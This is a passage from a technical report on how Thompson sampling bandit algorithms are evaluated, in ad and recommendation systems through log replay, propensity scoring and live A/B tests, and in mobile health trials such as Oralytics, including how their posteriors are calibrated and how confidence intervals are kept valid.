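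On a live platform, the closest substitute is to choose some actions at random. If the app did so in 1% of 10,000 rounds, it would send each message to about 50 randomly chosen users and lose about 5 walks. But the success rate among 50 users has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, too large to test a posterior with a standard deviation of 2 points. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take 2,500 randomly chosen users per message and lose 250 walks, half as many as the coin toss loses.

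## Advertising and recommendation: replayed logs and live traffic

Web companies' logs record only how users responded to the items they were shown. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling*, Chapelle and Li (2011) dealt with this by simulating clicks on real advertisements and by replaying logs of news articles that Yahoo had shown at random.

### Simulated clicks on real advertisements

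In the advertising test, about 13,000 page visits arrived every hour for four days. For each visit, the algorithm chose among the eligible ads, of which there were 1,364 on average. It predicted clicks with a logistic model of about 17 million features, used a diagonal normal approximation for the posterior, and updated the model once an hour. The clicks came from a second logistic model, whose weights were a perturbed version of weights fitted to real clicks. Chapelle and Li therefore knew every ad's true click probability and could calculate regret:

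| Rule | Regret in click-through rate (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Thompson sampling, standard deviations × 0.25 | 4.45 |
| Thompson sampling, standard deviations × 0.5 | 3.72 |
| Thompson sampling, unchanged | 3.81 |
| LinUCB, best of three settings | 4.14 |
| Epsilon-greedy, best of three settings | 4.98 |
| Greedy | 5.00 |
| Random choice | 31.95 |

Greedy did well for a rule that started with no data, probably because differences between visits made it explore by accident. Epsilon-greedy barely improved on it. With ε = 0.01, the random choices alone add about 0.3 to the regret, which cancels most of the benefit of making them.

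Halving the posterior's standard deviations lowered regret by only 0.09. Chapelle and Li give no margins of error, so this could be chance. They found a clearer pattern in a simulation with ten actions and no contexts, where the best action succeeded 50% of the time and the others 48%. They narrowed each beta posterior by dividing both its parameters by a number α below 1. They state that this multiplies the variance by about α², but the factor is closer to α, because the variance of a beta distribution is roughly inversely proportional to the sum of its parameters. Their narrowest setting, α = 0.25, therefore halves the standard deviation. Narrower posteriors often had lower average regret at first but higher regret after millions of rounds, and a few runs went very badly. Phan and colleagues later also found large variation between runs with a narrow posterior.

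Chapelle and Li also checked calibration in the advertising test and found that the 95% intervals contained the true click probability 95.1% of the time. But the simulated clicks came from the same kind of model that the algorithm assumed, so the check doesn't test calibration when the model is wrong. Chapelle and Li don't report coverage separately for ads that the algorithm rarely showed, which matter most for exploration.

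### How log replay works

For the news test, Chapelle and Li used a method that Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) had analyzed in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*. The method requires a log in which the site picked each article uniformly at random. The evaluator goes through the logged visits in order and gives the algorithm each user's features. If the algorithm picks the article that the site showed, the evaluator reveals whether the user clicked, and the algorithm learns from the result. Otherwise, the evaluator skips the visit without updating the algorithm.

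With K articles, the evaluator keeps each visit with probability 1/K, regardless of the user's features and what the algorithm has seen so far. The kept visits are therefore a random sample of all visits. Li, Chu and colleagues prove that if visits are independent draws from one fixed distribution, every possible history has the same probability in the replay as in live use.

Replay requires a log in which the choices were made at random. Suppose message B works 70% of the time on sunny days and 30% of the time on rainy days, and the walking app's old rule sent it only on sunny days. A replay of "always send B" would keep only the sunny days and give a success rate of 70%. If half of all days are sunny, the true rate is 50%.

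Replaying T rounds with K options uses KT logged visits on average, so testing an algorithm for 10,000 rounds with 20 articles takes 200,000 visits. Replay was feasible for the news site, which had about 20 articles at a time, but not for the advertising test, which had 1,364 ads to choose from at each visit. A four-day log of 1.25 million visits would leave about 900 rounds.

An unbiased replay can still give an estimate far from the true average reward if the evaluator runs it only once. Li, Chu and colleagues describe an algorithm that chooses an action from the first user's features and then repeats it forever. Depending on that user, the action is always right or always wrong, so the average reward is 0.5 but each replay gives 0 or 1. The three algorithms they tested were much more stable. Across 100 random halves of one day's log, the click rate varied by 2.4% of its mean for epsilon-greedy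 and by less than 1.5% for the two UCB rules. These halves share many visits and all come from one day, so they understate how much results would vary from day to day.

Li, Chu and colleagues also compared replay with live results at Yahoo. Editors sometimes forced an article onto the page without logging it, so the researchers calculated the ratio of the replayed click rate to the live one for each algorithm. If replay ranks algorithms correctly, this ratio should be the same for every algorithm on a given day. The fitted slope between the ratios was 1.02 over 16 days for two simple rules, and 1.11 over 18 days for a contextual logistic model and one of those rules. The researchers consider this close enough for reliable comparisons. However, in their own replays LinUCB had a click rate only 4% higher than a UCB rule without contexts, so an 11% discrepancy could reverse such a ranking.

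News also violates the assumption that visits come from one fixed distribution, because an article stays active for between a few hours and two days and its click rate falls as it ages. *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014) points out that replay skips visits, which leaves an algorithm fewer to learn from while each article is active. If 100,000 logged visits arrive during that time and there are 20 articles, the replayed algorithm learns from only 5,000 of them. This favors simple algorithms that need little data. The paper considers it the most likely reason why a rule much like UCB that ignored contexts won a competition that used replay on Yahoo's news data.

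### Delayed feedback

Real systems usually update in batches, so the algorithm chooses for many users with the same posterior. Chapelle and Li simulated this with ten items, one of which was replaced by a new item about once every 1,000 rounds. The table shows average regret after a million rounds:

| Rounds between updates | UCB | Thompson sampling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 24,145 | 9,105 |
| 100 | 37,141 | 11,550 |
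| 1,000 | 226,220 | 59,256 |

A UCB rule without contexts gives every user in a batch the same item, so it repeats a bad choice until the next update. Thompson sampling draws a new model for each user, which spreads the batch over several items.

The news replay had the same pattern. It used over 34 million random visits from seven days in June 2009. Each article had its own 21-weight logistic model, updated every 10, 30 or 60 minutes. Thompson sampling was competitive at every delay. UCB worked well with 10-minute updates but much worse with longer delays, and with hourly updates Thompson sampling had a significantly higher click rate than the other methods.

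Updating in batches also makes a bad prior more harmful. Suppose the best thumbnail for a video has a click rate of 3%, and the site adds a new one with a uniform prior. The prior gives the new thumbnail a 97% chance of being better, so it gets 97% of the traffic until the next update. *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (2026) sets the prior so that a new item beats the current winner with a chosen probability. The paper tested the method live on a thumbnail system with millions of users. In one example the new thumbnail eventually won, and in another it started with 10% of the traffic and quickly lost most of it after poor results. These examples show how the allocation responds to data, but they don't measure how many clicks the new prior gained overall.

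### Recovering the probability of each choice

Replay discards most of the log and needs choices made uniformly at random, which loses clicks. *Inverse propensity scoring* can use a log from any randomized rule, as long as the probability of each logged choice is known. It weights each reward by the probability that the new rule would make the logged choice, divided by the probability that the old rule made it. For example, suppose the app sent message B with probability 0.3 and an analyst wants to know how well "always send B" would have worked. Each walk after message B counts as 1/0.3, or about 3.3 walks, and each walk after message A counts as 0.

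Thompson sampling never calculates these probabilities. *Counterfactual Inference under Thompson Sampling* (Jeunen, 2025) cites a Netflix team that considered this the method's main drawback and therefore used replay instead. The paper derives formulas that recover the probabilities from the posterior at the time of each choice. The probability of choosing an action is the probability that its sampled score exceeds all the others. If the scores are normally distributed, standard software can compute this as a multivariate normal probability. For yes-or-no rewards with beta posteriors, it is a finite sum. For example, if actions A and B both started with uniform priors, and A has had one success and one failure while B has had one failure, the sum gives B a 0.3 probability of being chosen.

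The formulas treat the actions' scores as independent, which is correct if each action has its own weights, as in the news test, but not if actions share weights. In the earlier example with two evening messages, a shared draw almost always chose B, while separate draws chose it with probability 0.64. An analyst who used 0.64 for a log that contained only message B would weight every walk by 1/0.64 and overestimate B's success rate by 56%. The normal formula is easy to correct, because the same software accepts the true covariance of the score differences.

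Jeunen tested the formulas on synthetic data with ten actions, and the estimates converged to the true value as the log grew from 100 to a million rounds. But a different randomized rule had collected the data, and Thompson sampling was the new rule being evaluated, so the experiment doesn't test logs that Thompson sampling collected, where the probabilities can become extremely small. If the app sent a message with probability 0.002, a single walk after that message counts as 500 walks. Such small probabilities are more common when the posterior is too narrow.

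### Results from recommendation platforms

Zhu and Van Roy (2023), in *Scalable Neural Contextual Bandit for Recommender Systems*, combined Thompson sampling with an epinet, a small network that adds uncertainty estimates to a large one. Apart from a small synthetic test, their results come from logged data. The first dataset, from Microsoft's news service, records which of several displayed articles each user clicked, so the experimenters know the outcome of every available choice. The second is an almost complete table of 1,411 users' responses to 3,327 videos.

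On the news data, the method had a click rate of 22.8%, compared with 20.9% for the best method without an epinet, a relative gain of 9%. It reached a click rate of 20% after 62,000 visits, while the best alternative needed 142,000. Part of the gain came from a better network. When all methods used the same standard network, the click rates were 18.1% for greedy, 20.9% for an ensemble and 21.9% for the epinet. These comparisons support exploration, but every network started untrained. A real platform would first train on its old data and have less to discover. On the video data, the gain was about 6% for users outside the training set but only about 3% during learning.

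Jeon, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Epinet for Content Cold Start*, ran a five-day A/B test on Facebook Reels, with about 12 million users randomly assigned to each group. Their algorithm proposed videos that had fewer than 10,000 views, and a separate ranking system decided whether users saw them. Total views of these videos rose by 17%. Likes and completions per view also rose, with the largest gain in likes for the least-seen videos.

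This is the most direct live evidence for Thompson sampling with a neural network, but the greedy control lacked both the epinet and the extra prediction network to which the epinet was attached. That network could have improved the recommendations without any exploration. A third group with the extra network but no random draws would have separated the two effects.

Two other live tests used confidence bounds instead of Thompson sampling. Guo, Ktena and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Bayesian Bandits*, tested exploration in Twitter's advertising system for two weeks, with 2% of traffic for each version. They obtained 100 predictions for each ad by randomly switching off units in one layer of the network (*dropout*), and ranked ads by the fifth-highest prediction. The system served 2% more ads, but revenue was flat and product metrics did not directly improve. The rate of negative responses,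 such as dismissing an ad, was almost unchanged, whereas it had doubled in an earlier live test of epsilon-greedy.

The main benefit was better data. On about 160,000 randomly served ads, the exploring model separated clicks from non-clicks slightly better than the other model, scoring 68.4% against 67.1%, where 50% is chance. Other parts of the advertising system used the exploring model's predictions as click probabilities, but they were too high, so the team had to scale them down. A system that uses its predictions to set prices needs the mean for pricing and the optimistic value only for ranking.

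Guo, Ktena and colleagues had also compared dropout with bootstrapped networks offline, on ratings of 300 ads by 120 people. Bootstrapped networks with a UCB rule had a click rate 139% above random choice, compared with 95% for the same networks with Thompson sampling and 92% for greedy. But each run had only 840 choices, and the dropout model's gain went from 86% to 61% to 129% as pretraining increased from 100 to 200 to 500 passes over the data. The ranking of the methods may therefore be mostly noise.

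Thompson sampling can also divide traffic among whole recommendation systems. Hejazinia, Eastman and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerated learning from recommender systems using multi-armed bandit*, did this on the holiday rental site Vrbo, without contexts and with clicks as the reward. Every night, they drew 10,000 sets of click rates from the posterior and gave each of four recommenders a share of the next day's traffic equal to the share of draws in which it was best. These shares are the choice probabilities, so the site can log them. Within two weeks, one recommender had all the traffic. A separate A/B test of an earlier winner found 10.8% more clicks than the existing system, but the increase in bookings was only 0.3%, with a margin of 0.87.

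### Why an A/B test can hide the value of exploration

Suppose half of the walking app's users get an exploring algorithm and the other half get a greedy one, and both algorithms train on everyone's data. Exploration loses 50 walks but reveals that message B is better for new users, and sending it then gains each group 500 walks. The greedy group gets this gain without exploring, so the test shows the exploring algorithm 50 walks behind. If the greedy algorithm had learned only from its own users, it would not have discovered this, and the exploring algorithm would have been 450 walks ahead.

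Guo, Naeff and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Online Bandit Exploration In Large-Scale Recommender System*, measured this leakage with live users of Meta's short videos. Their exploring algorithm added a UCB bonus to the score of topics that a user had rarely seen. The exploring and control groups shared a model trained on all users for three weeks, then each group had a model trained only on its own data for two weeks. Plays in the exploring group rose at first, then the advantage shrank, and it grew again after the models were separated. The overall gain was around 0.5%. The pattern fits leakage, but other changes over time could have contributed because the separate models always came second.

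They also measured how closely each user's recommendations matched Thompson sampling by comparing the share of recommendations for each of 30 topics with the posterior probability that the topic was the user's favorite. In the control group the mismatch was larger for more active users, because the system had data on which topics looked promising but didn't recommend them. The measure depends on their beta posteriors, which treat topics as independent. If those posteriors are badly calibrated, a good recommender could score poorly.

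Leakage can occur even with separate models, because a new video that finds its audience through exploration becomes more visible to everyone, including the control group. *Online Matching* (2023) therefore splits the videos as well as the users. One experiment divided about ten million recent videos into ten slices and gave one slice to 6% of user traffic. More videos found an audience, and overall user engagement fell by only 0.05%. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023), with experiments on a platform serving billions of users, argues that the benefits of this larger supply of videos can eventually outweigh the initial loss to users. A five-day test is unlikely to detect such a gain.

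Jeon and colleagues' test had a related problem, because both groups' models trained on data pooled from many other recommendation systems. They argue that little information passed between the groups because the two groups' users had sufficiently different representations in the model. This argument is not convincing, since random assignment should make two groups of 12 million users very similar on average. Leakage would have made exploration look less valuable than it was, so it can't explain the positive result.

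### Unknown regret and selective publication

No live test in this section measures regret, because nobody knows what the best possible rule would have earned. If two versions of the walking app get 46% and 45% of users to walk, the first is one percentage point better. The first version's regret is one point per user if the best possible rule would get 47% of users to walk, and 24 points if it would get 70%.

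A simulation can supply the missing rewards, but those rewards depend on the simulator. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) simulated a test of marketing messages, setting each message's true open rate to the rate observed in a field experiment. With 30 AI-refined messages, 10 human-written ones and 100,000 rounds, Thompson sampling had 66% less regret than always sending the best human-written message. That baseline never sends an AI-refined message, so the reduction reflects both better messages and better allocation. Thompson sampling and equal allocation found the best message about equally well. Observed rates vary more than true rates because of sampling error, so the gaps between messages were probably larger in the simulation than in reality.

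Companies also choose which results to publish. Li, Chu and colleagues report only relative click rates, to protect business information. Companies do sometimes publish disappointing results, as Twitter did when it reported flat revenue, but outsiders don't know how many tests a company ran. If a company tested ten exploration methods that had no effect, and each test had a standard error of 0.3%, the best of the ten would on average show a gain of about 0.46%. This is close to the gain in plays that Guo, Naeff and colleagues reported.

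## Health trials: learning while treating, and measuring effects afterwards

In a health trial run with Thompson sampling, the algorithm uses the data to give people better treatment during the trial, and researchers use the same data afterwards to estimate how well each treatment works. These aims conflict because an algorithm with low regret soon collects very little data on the worse treatment.

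### The Oralytics trial

Oralytics is a toothbrush and phone app for people at risk of dental disease. The toothbrush records how long and how hard a person brushes, and the app can send prompts, such as feedback on recent brushing or news of a small gift. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the main trial, which ran from September 2023 to July 2024. It enrolled 79 people from dental clinics in Los Angeles, about five every two weeks, and each took part for 70 days. The algorithm decided twice a day whether to send a prompt, so it made 140 decisions per person. An engineering fault made the data for seven people unusable.

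The outcome is the number of seconds spent brushing, minus any seconds with too much pressure, capped at 180. The algorithm's reward also subtracts a penalty when it prompts someone who has had many prompts recently, because too many prompts may make later ones less effective. In *Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2024), Trella and colleagues explain that 140 noisy observations per person are too few to model how each prompt changes a person's later behavior, so they chose a contextual bandit and used the penalty as a proxy for the delayed effects.

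The model is a Bayesian linear regression on five features f, which are the time of day, recent brushing, recent prompts, whether the person opened the app the day before, and a constant:

reward = f·α₀ + π f·α₁ + (A − π) f·β + noise.

A is 1 if the algorithm sends a prompt and 0 if not, π is the probability of sending one, and f·β is the prompt's effect. The first two terms model how a person brushes whether or not a prompt is sent. Errors in them don't systematically distort the estimate of β, because A − π averages zero given the context.

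Trella and colleagues built the prior from a pilot study with nine participants. Under this prior, a prompt has no effect on average, unless the person opened the app the day before, when it adds 53 seconds. For such a person who has been brushing for about 90 seconds a session and getting prompts half the time, the morning effect has a prior standard deviation of about 59 seconds. Ordinary Thompson sampling would therefore send a prompt with probability Φ(53/59) = 0.82. For a person who hadn't opened the app, the probability would be 0.5. The algorithm used this prior for roughly the first five weeks, until 15 people had started, and then updated its posterior every Sunday.

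The algorithm used one set of weights for all participants. A person's outcome varied from session to session with a standard deviation of about 62 seconds. If the algorithm prompts someone in a third of 140 sessions, an estimate of the average effect from that person's data alone has a standard error of about 11 seconds. Pooling data from 72 people reduces the standard error to 1.3 seconds if everyone responds in the same way.

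The researchers had registered the algorithm in advance and did not want to change it during the trial, so they prepared for breakdowns. Every morning the system produced a schedule of prompts for the next 70 days, and the app kept the last schedule it had received. When the servers went down in November and again in January, about two dozen people continued on their old schedules each time.

### What the algorithm learned

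To test whether the algorithm had learned anything, Trella and colleagues looked at 16 combinations of the features. For each combination, they simulated the trial 500 times with a prompt that had no effect in that situation, then compared the resulting estimates with those from the real trial.

In the evening, the algorithm learned to send prompts to people who had been brushing for about 28 seconds, had received few prompts and hadn't opened the app. Chance alone rarely produced such an estimate of the prompts' effect. In the morning, it learned not to send prompts to people who had been brushing for about 100 seconds, had received more prompts and had opened the app. The penalty for frequent prompts could explain part of this, so the result doesn't mean that prompts made these people brush worse. In a third situation, the algorithm also seemed to be learning that prompts worked, but simulations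 in which prompts had no effect produced very similar estimates.

These tests depend on a simulator that Trella and colleagues fitted to data from the same trial, with a separate model for each person. The comparison was also made by eye, and a pattern that occurs by chance one time in twenty would turn up about once across 16 situations.

The same simulator supported the decision to pool. Simulated participants brushed for an average of 69.7 seconds with the pooled algorithm and 69.4 seconds when the algorithm learned separately for each person. The difference is too large to be simulation noise, but it is small.

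Trella and colleagues leave the trial's primary analysis, the effect of prompts on brushing, to separate work. A later analysis suggests that this effect will be hard to detect. In *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026) examined 69 of the participants and found 1,808 half-day windows that contained both a prompt and a brushing session. In 47.6% of these windows, the person had brushed before the prompt arrived. The app timed prompts by the brushing times people reported at enrollment, but many people's habits differed from those times or drifted away from them. A prompt that arrives after brushing cannot improve that session, so the data probably understate the effect of a well-timed prompt.

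A follow-up trial therefore adapts the timing. A separate Bayesian regression for each person predicts when the next session will start, and the app sends the prompt before that time by a multiple of the prediction's standard deviation. The standard deviation should include noise, because the prompt has to precede a particular session rather than the average one. Among the 20 people who had finished by April 2026, the adaptive time fell within the three hours before brushing in 59% of windows with a session, compared with 49% for the times people had reported. The trial sends prompts with a fixed probability of 0.5 instead of using Thompson sampling to decide whether to send them. This gives an average of one prompt a day and is close to the best split for estimating a prompt's effect.

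### How much to share between people

Full pooling gives a misleading posterior if people respond differently. If the effect of a prompt varied between people with a standard deviation of 10 seconds, the pooled posterior could have a standard deviation near 1.3 seconds and still be wrong by about 10 seconds for a typical person. Learning separately for each person avoids this problem, but the standard error remains 11 seconds.

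Tomkins, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *IntelligentPooling*, proposed a compromise. Each person's weights are the sum of population weights and a personal deviation, and the algorithm estimates from the data how large these deviations usually are. If the population average is well known, the estimate for one person gives that person's own data a weight of

τ² / (τ² + s²),

where τ is the standard deviation of the effect between people and s is the standard error of the person's own estimate. With the Oralytics noise, s is about 35 seconds after one week and 11 after ten weeks. If τ is 5 seconds, the person's own data get a weight of 2% after one week and 17% after ten. If τ is 20 seconds, the weights are 25% and 76%.

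Tomkins and colleagues tested the method in a simulator based on mobile health data, where it had 26% lower regret than a state-of-the-art alternative. They also ran it in a pilot within a live clinical trial. The pilot showed that the method could work in real time but gave only preliminary evidence of a benefit. They prove a regret bound similar to Agrawal and Goyal's. A version with an extra deviation for each period gives more weight to recent data, so it can adapt when people's responses fade.

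The algorithm treats its estimate of τ as exact. With few participants, this estimate can be far off, and if it is too low, the posterior for each person will be too narrow.

### The sodium trial

The LowSalt4Life 2 trial tests whether phone notifications help people with high blood pressure eat less salt. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025) explains the reasons for its design. Half of the participants get only an app. The other half also get notifications when their phone detects that they have arrived at a grocery store or restaurant. For two months the app sends these with a probability of 80%. Then half of the notification group continues as before, and the app switches to Thompson sampling for the rest.

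The app cannot observe what people eat, and repeated questionnaires would burden them and leave many gaps. The researchers therefore use a substitute reward, which is 1 if the person opens the app within 30 minutes. They acknowledge that this may work less well over time, because people who have learned to choose low-salt food may no longer need the app. The algorithm would then send them fewer notifications than it should.

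The researchers expected only two to four decisions per person per week, and refitting the model takes a lot of computation, so they update it only twice for each person, two and four months after enrollment. The model is a logistic regression with population weights and personal deviations, as in IntelligentPooling. Its priors pull the weights towards zero, most strongly for complicated combinations of features. Without such priors, a few coincidences could produce extreme weights. For example, if everyone who got a notification on a holiday happened to open the app, an ordinary logistic regression would push the weight for that combination towards infinity.

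Some contexts also have no data at first. If enrollment starts in summer, the first updates include no data from cold days, so the algorithm uses the probability for the nearest category, such as "cool", or averages over the categories it has seen. When a feature is missing, it records the value as "unknown".

Gonzalez and colleagues compared their model with a simpler and a more complicated one on simulated trials. When the effect of notifications was the same in every context, the simple model had the lowest regret and theirs had the second lowest. When the effect varied a lot, theirs did about as well as the complicated model, and the simple one did much worse. They ran the complicated model on only five data sets per setting because each run took more than 14 days.

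They also report a calibration check, but of the software, not the posterior. They grouped decisions by the intended probability of a notification and compared it with how often the app actually sent one. The two matched in most groups. This only shows that the app carried out the algorithm's choices, so a posterior that was far too narrow could still pass the check.

### Limits on the probabilities

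All of these designs limit how strongly the algorithm can favor one action. The sodium trial caps the probability of a notification at 0.95. The trial of MiWaves, an app for people who want to reduce their cannabis use, keeps the probability of a prompt between 0.2 and 0.8, according to *MiWaves Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2024). Oralytics also limits its probabilities, and *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022) used limits of 0.1 and 0.9 in its design simulations.

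*Personalized HeartSteps* (2019), which describes an algorithm for suggesting walks, gives two reasons for such limits on action probabilities. They keep the algorithm exploring, and they let researchers use the data to evaluate other rules after the trial. With a lower limit of 0.1, for example, inverse propensity weights never exceed 10.

The limits add linear regret, as a fixed ε does in epsilon-greedy. With limits of 0.1 and 0.9, the walking app would lose at least 100 walks in 10,000 rounds. For a trial with about 10,000 decisions, this is a modest loss in return for data that researchers can analyze. Gonzalez and colleagues leave this loss out of their figures because they measure regret against a rule that takes the best action 95% of the time.

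Oralytics and MiWaves also change how the posterior determines the probability of sending a prompt within these limits. Ordinary Thompson sampling sends a prompt with the posterior probability that its effect is positive. If the true effect is zero, this probability does not converge, because the estimate and its standard error both shrink towards zero as data accumulate, and their ratio stays random. One run of the trial might end up sending the prompt 90% of the time, and an identical second run 10%.

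The two trials instead apply a smooth S-shaped curve to each possible value of the effect and average the results over the posterior. An effect near zero always gives a probability near the middle of the curve, so repeated trials would produce similar probabilities. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella et al., 2024) gives this replicability as the reason for the curve.

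### Why ordinary confidence intervals fail

Equally good actions also make the usual confidence interval unreliable. This interval is the average reward plus or minus a multiple of its standard error, and it is reliable if the number of trials doesn't depend on the rewards. Under Thompson sampling it does, so averages tend to be too low, as they were for the message that the app dropped after one failure.

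Halder, Pan and Khamaru (2025), in *Stable Thompson Sampling*, studied Thompson sampling for actions with normal rewards and no contexts. They ran 10,000 simulations, each with two actions and T = 10,000 rounds. When the mean rewards differed by 1 and the noise variance was 1, how often each action was chosen was predictable, with the worse action getting about 2 log T, or 18, rounds and the better one getting the rest. When the two actions were equally good, the first action's share of the rounds was spread almost evenly between 0 and 1 across simulations, and the usual confidence intervals contained the true means less often than they should. Regret is zero when both actions are equally good, whatever the algorithm does, so this problem doesn't show up in regret bounds.

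Ties may be common in health trials, because a prompt may well make no difference in many contexts.

### Widening the posterior to repair them

The intervals become valid if the algorithm is *stable*, which means that the number of times it takes each action, divided by some non-random number that depends on the horizon, approaches 1 as the horizon grows. Lai and Wei proved in 1982 that the average rewards are then approximately normal. Halder and colleagues achieve stability by multiplying the posterior variance by a factor γ that grows slowly with the horizon. In this report's terms, the inflation factor is √γ.

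Suppose two actions are equally good, but the first has an average one standard error of the difference higher. Ordinary Thompson sampling takes the first action with probability Φ(1) = 0.84. With the wider posterior, the probability is Φ(1/√γ), which is 0.63 for γ = 9.7 and 0.54 for γ = 100. As γ grows, chance differences matter less and the two actions approach equal shares. Over a long run, the averages will occasionally differ by more than one standard error, by an amount that grows with log log T, so γ has to grow faster than log log T to keep the shares nearly equal.

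Halder and colleagues simulated four actions, two of them tied for best, over 10,000 rounds. With γ = 4(log T)^0.4, which is 9.7 for T = 10,000, the intervals had close to the stated coverage for every action at all levels from 75% to 99%.

They describe the increase in regret as modest, because their bound is larger than that of ordinary Thompson sampling only by a factor of γ, up to constants. At this horizon, however, the factor is almost ten. An action worse by 1 gets about 180 trials instead of 18, and the regret rises in proportion. In return, the standard error of that action's average falls from about 0.24 to 0.07. Inflation for regret proofs is instead meant to ensure that the algorithm keeps trying the best action.

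The first version of the proof, from May 2025, covered two actions. The current version covers any number, as long as no more than two tie for best. *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (2026) removes that restriction. It also proves that adding a bonus to the mean works without widening the posterior. After drawing a score for each action, the algorithm adds √(2β log T / n), where n is the number of trials so far and β grows slowly with the horizon T. With β = 1, this is the margin of the UCB1 rule, and for an action with 100 trials at a horizon of 10,000 it is 0.43, more than four times the posterior standard deviation of 0.1. Increasing β has the same kind of drawback as increasing γ, because the number of trials of each worse action grows in proportion to β.

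Neither proof covers contexts, so neither applies to Oralytics or the sodium trial. These trials depend instead on knowing and limiting the probability of every choice. Pooling also lets one participant's brushing change the prompts that later participants get, so analysts can't treat participants as independent, as they would in an ordinary trial.

### What the trials can show about calibration

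No trial reveals the true effect of a prompt, so a trial can't show whether the posterior for that effect is calibrated. The Oralytics data can be used to check the noise variance, which the prior assumed to be 3,878. In the trial, the variance of each participant's outcomes averaged 3,883. But the uncertainty about the effect can still be wrong when the noise variance is right.

The noise isn't normally distributed either. People didn't brush at all in almost half of the sessions, and averaged about 130 seconds in the others. With thousands of observations, this probably matters little for the average effect, but it could matter in the early weeks or for an algorithm that learns from only one person's data.

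Behavior that changes over time is a more serious problem. Trella and colleagues' simulator includes the day of the study and whether it is a weekend, but the algorithm's model includes neither. If a prompt added 10 seconds in a person's first week and nothing in the tenth, the model would estimate something in between, and its posterior would keep narrowing around that value as more people joined. The sodium trial's model has separate terms for each period, which helps if responses change between periods but leaves less data for each one.

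The trials also provide few direct comparisons with other algorithms. Every Oralytics participant had the same algorithm, and the comparisons with alternatives come from the simulator. The simulated advantage of pooling, a third of a second, would be almost impossible to test on real people. The share of sessions in which people brushed varied between participants with a standard deviation of 23.5 percentage points, so their average scores probably varied by about 30 seconds. Without adjusting for how people brushed beforehand, a trial would need more than 100,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the advantage.

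The sodium trial comes closest to a direct test because it randomly assigns people to either Thompson sampling or a constant 80% probability of a notification. As in A/B tests on platforms, a difference between the groups would reflect the combined effect of all the ways the two policies differ. Thompson sampling might do better because it picks better moments or because it sends fewer notifications, and either could happen with a badly calibrated posterior.
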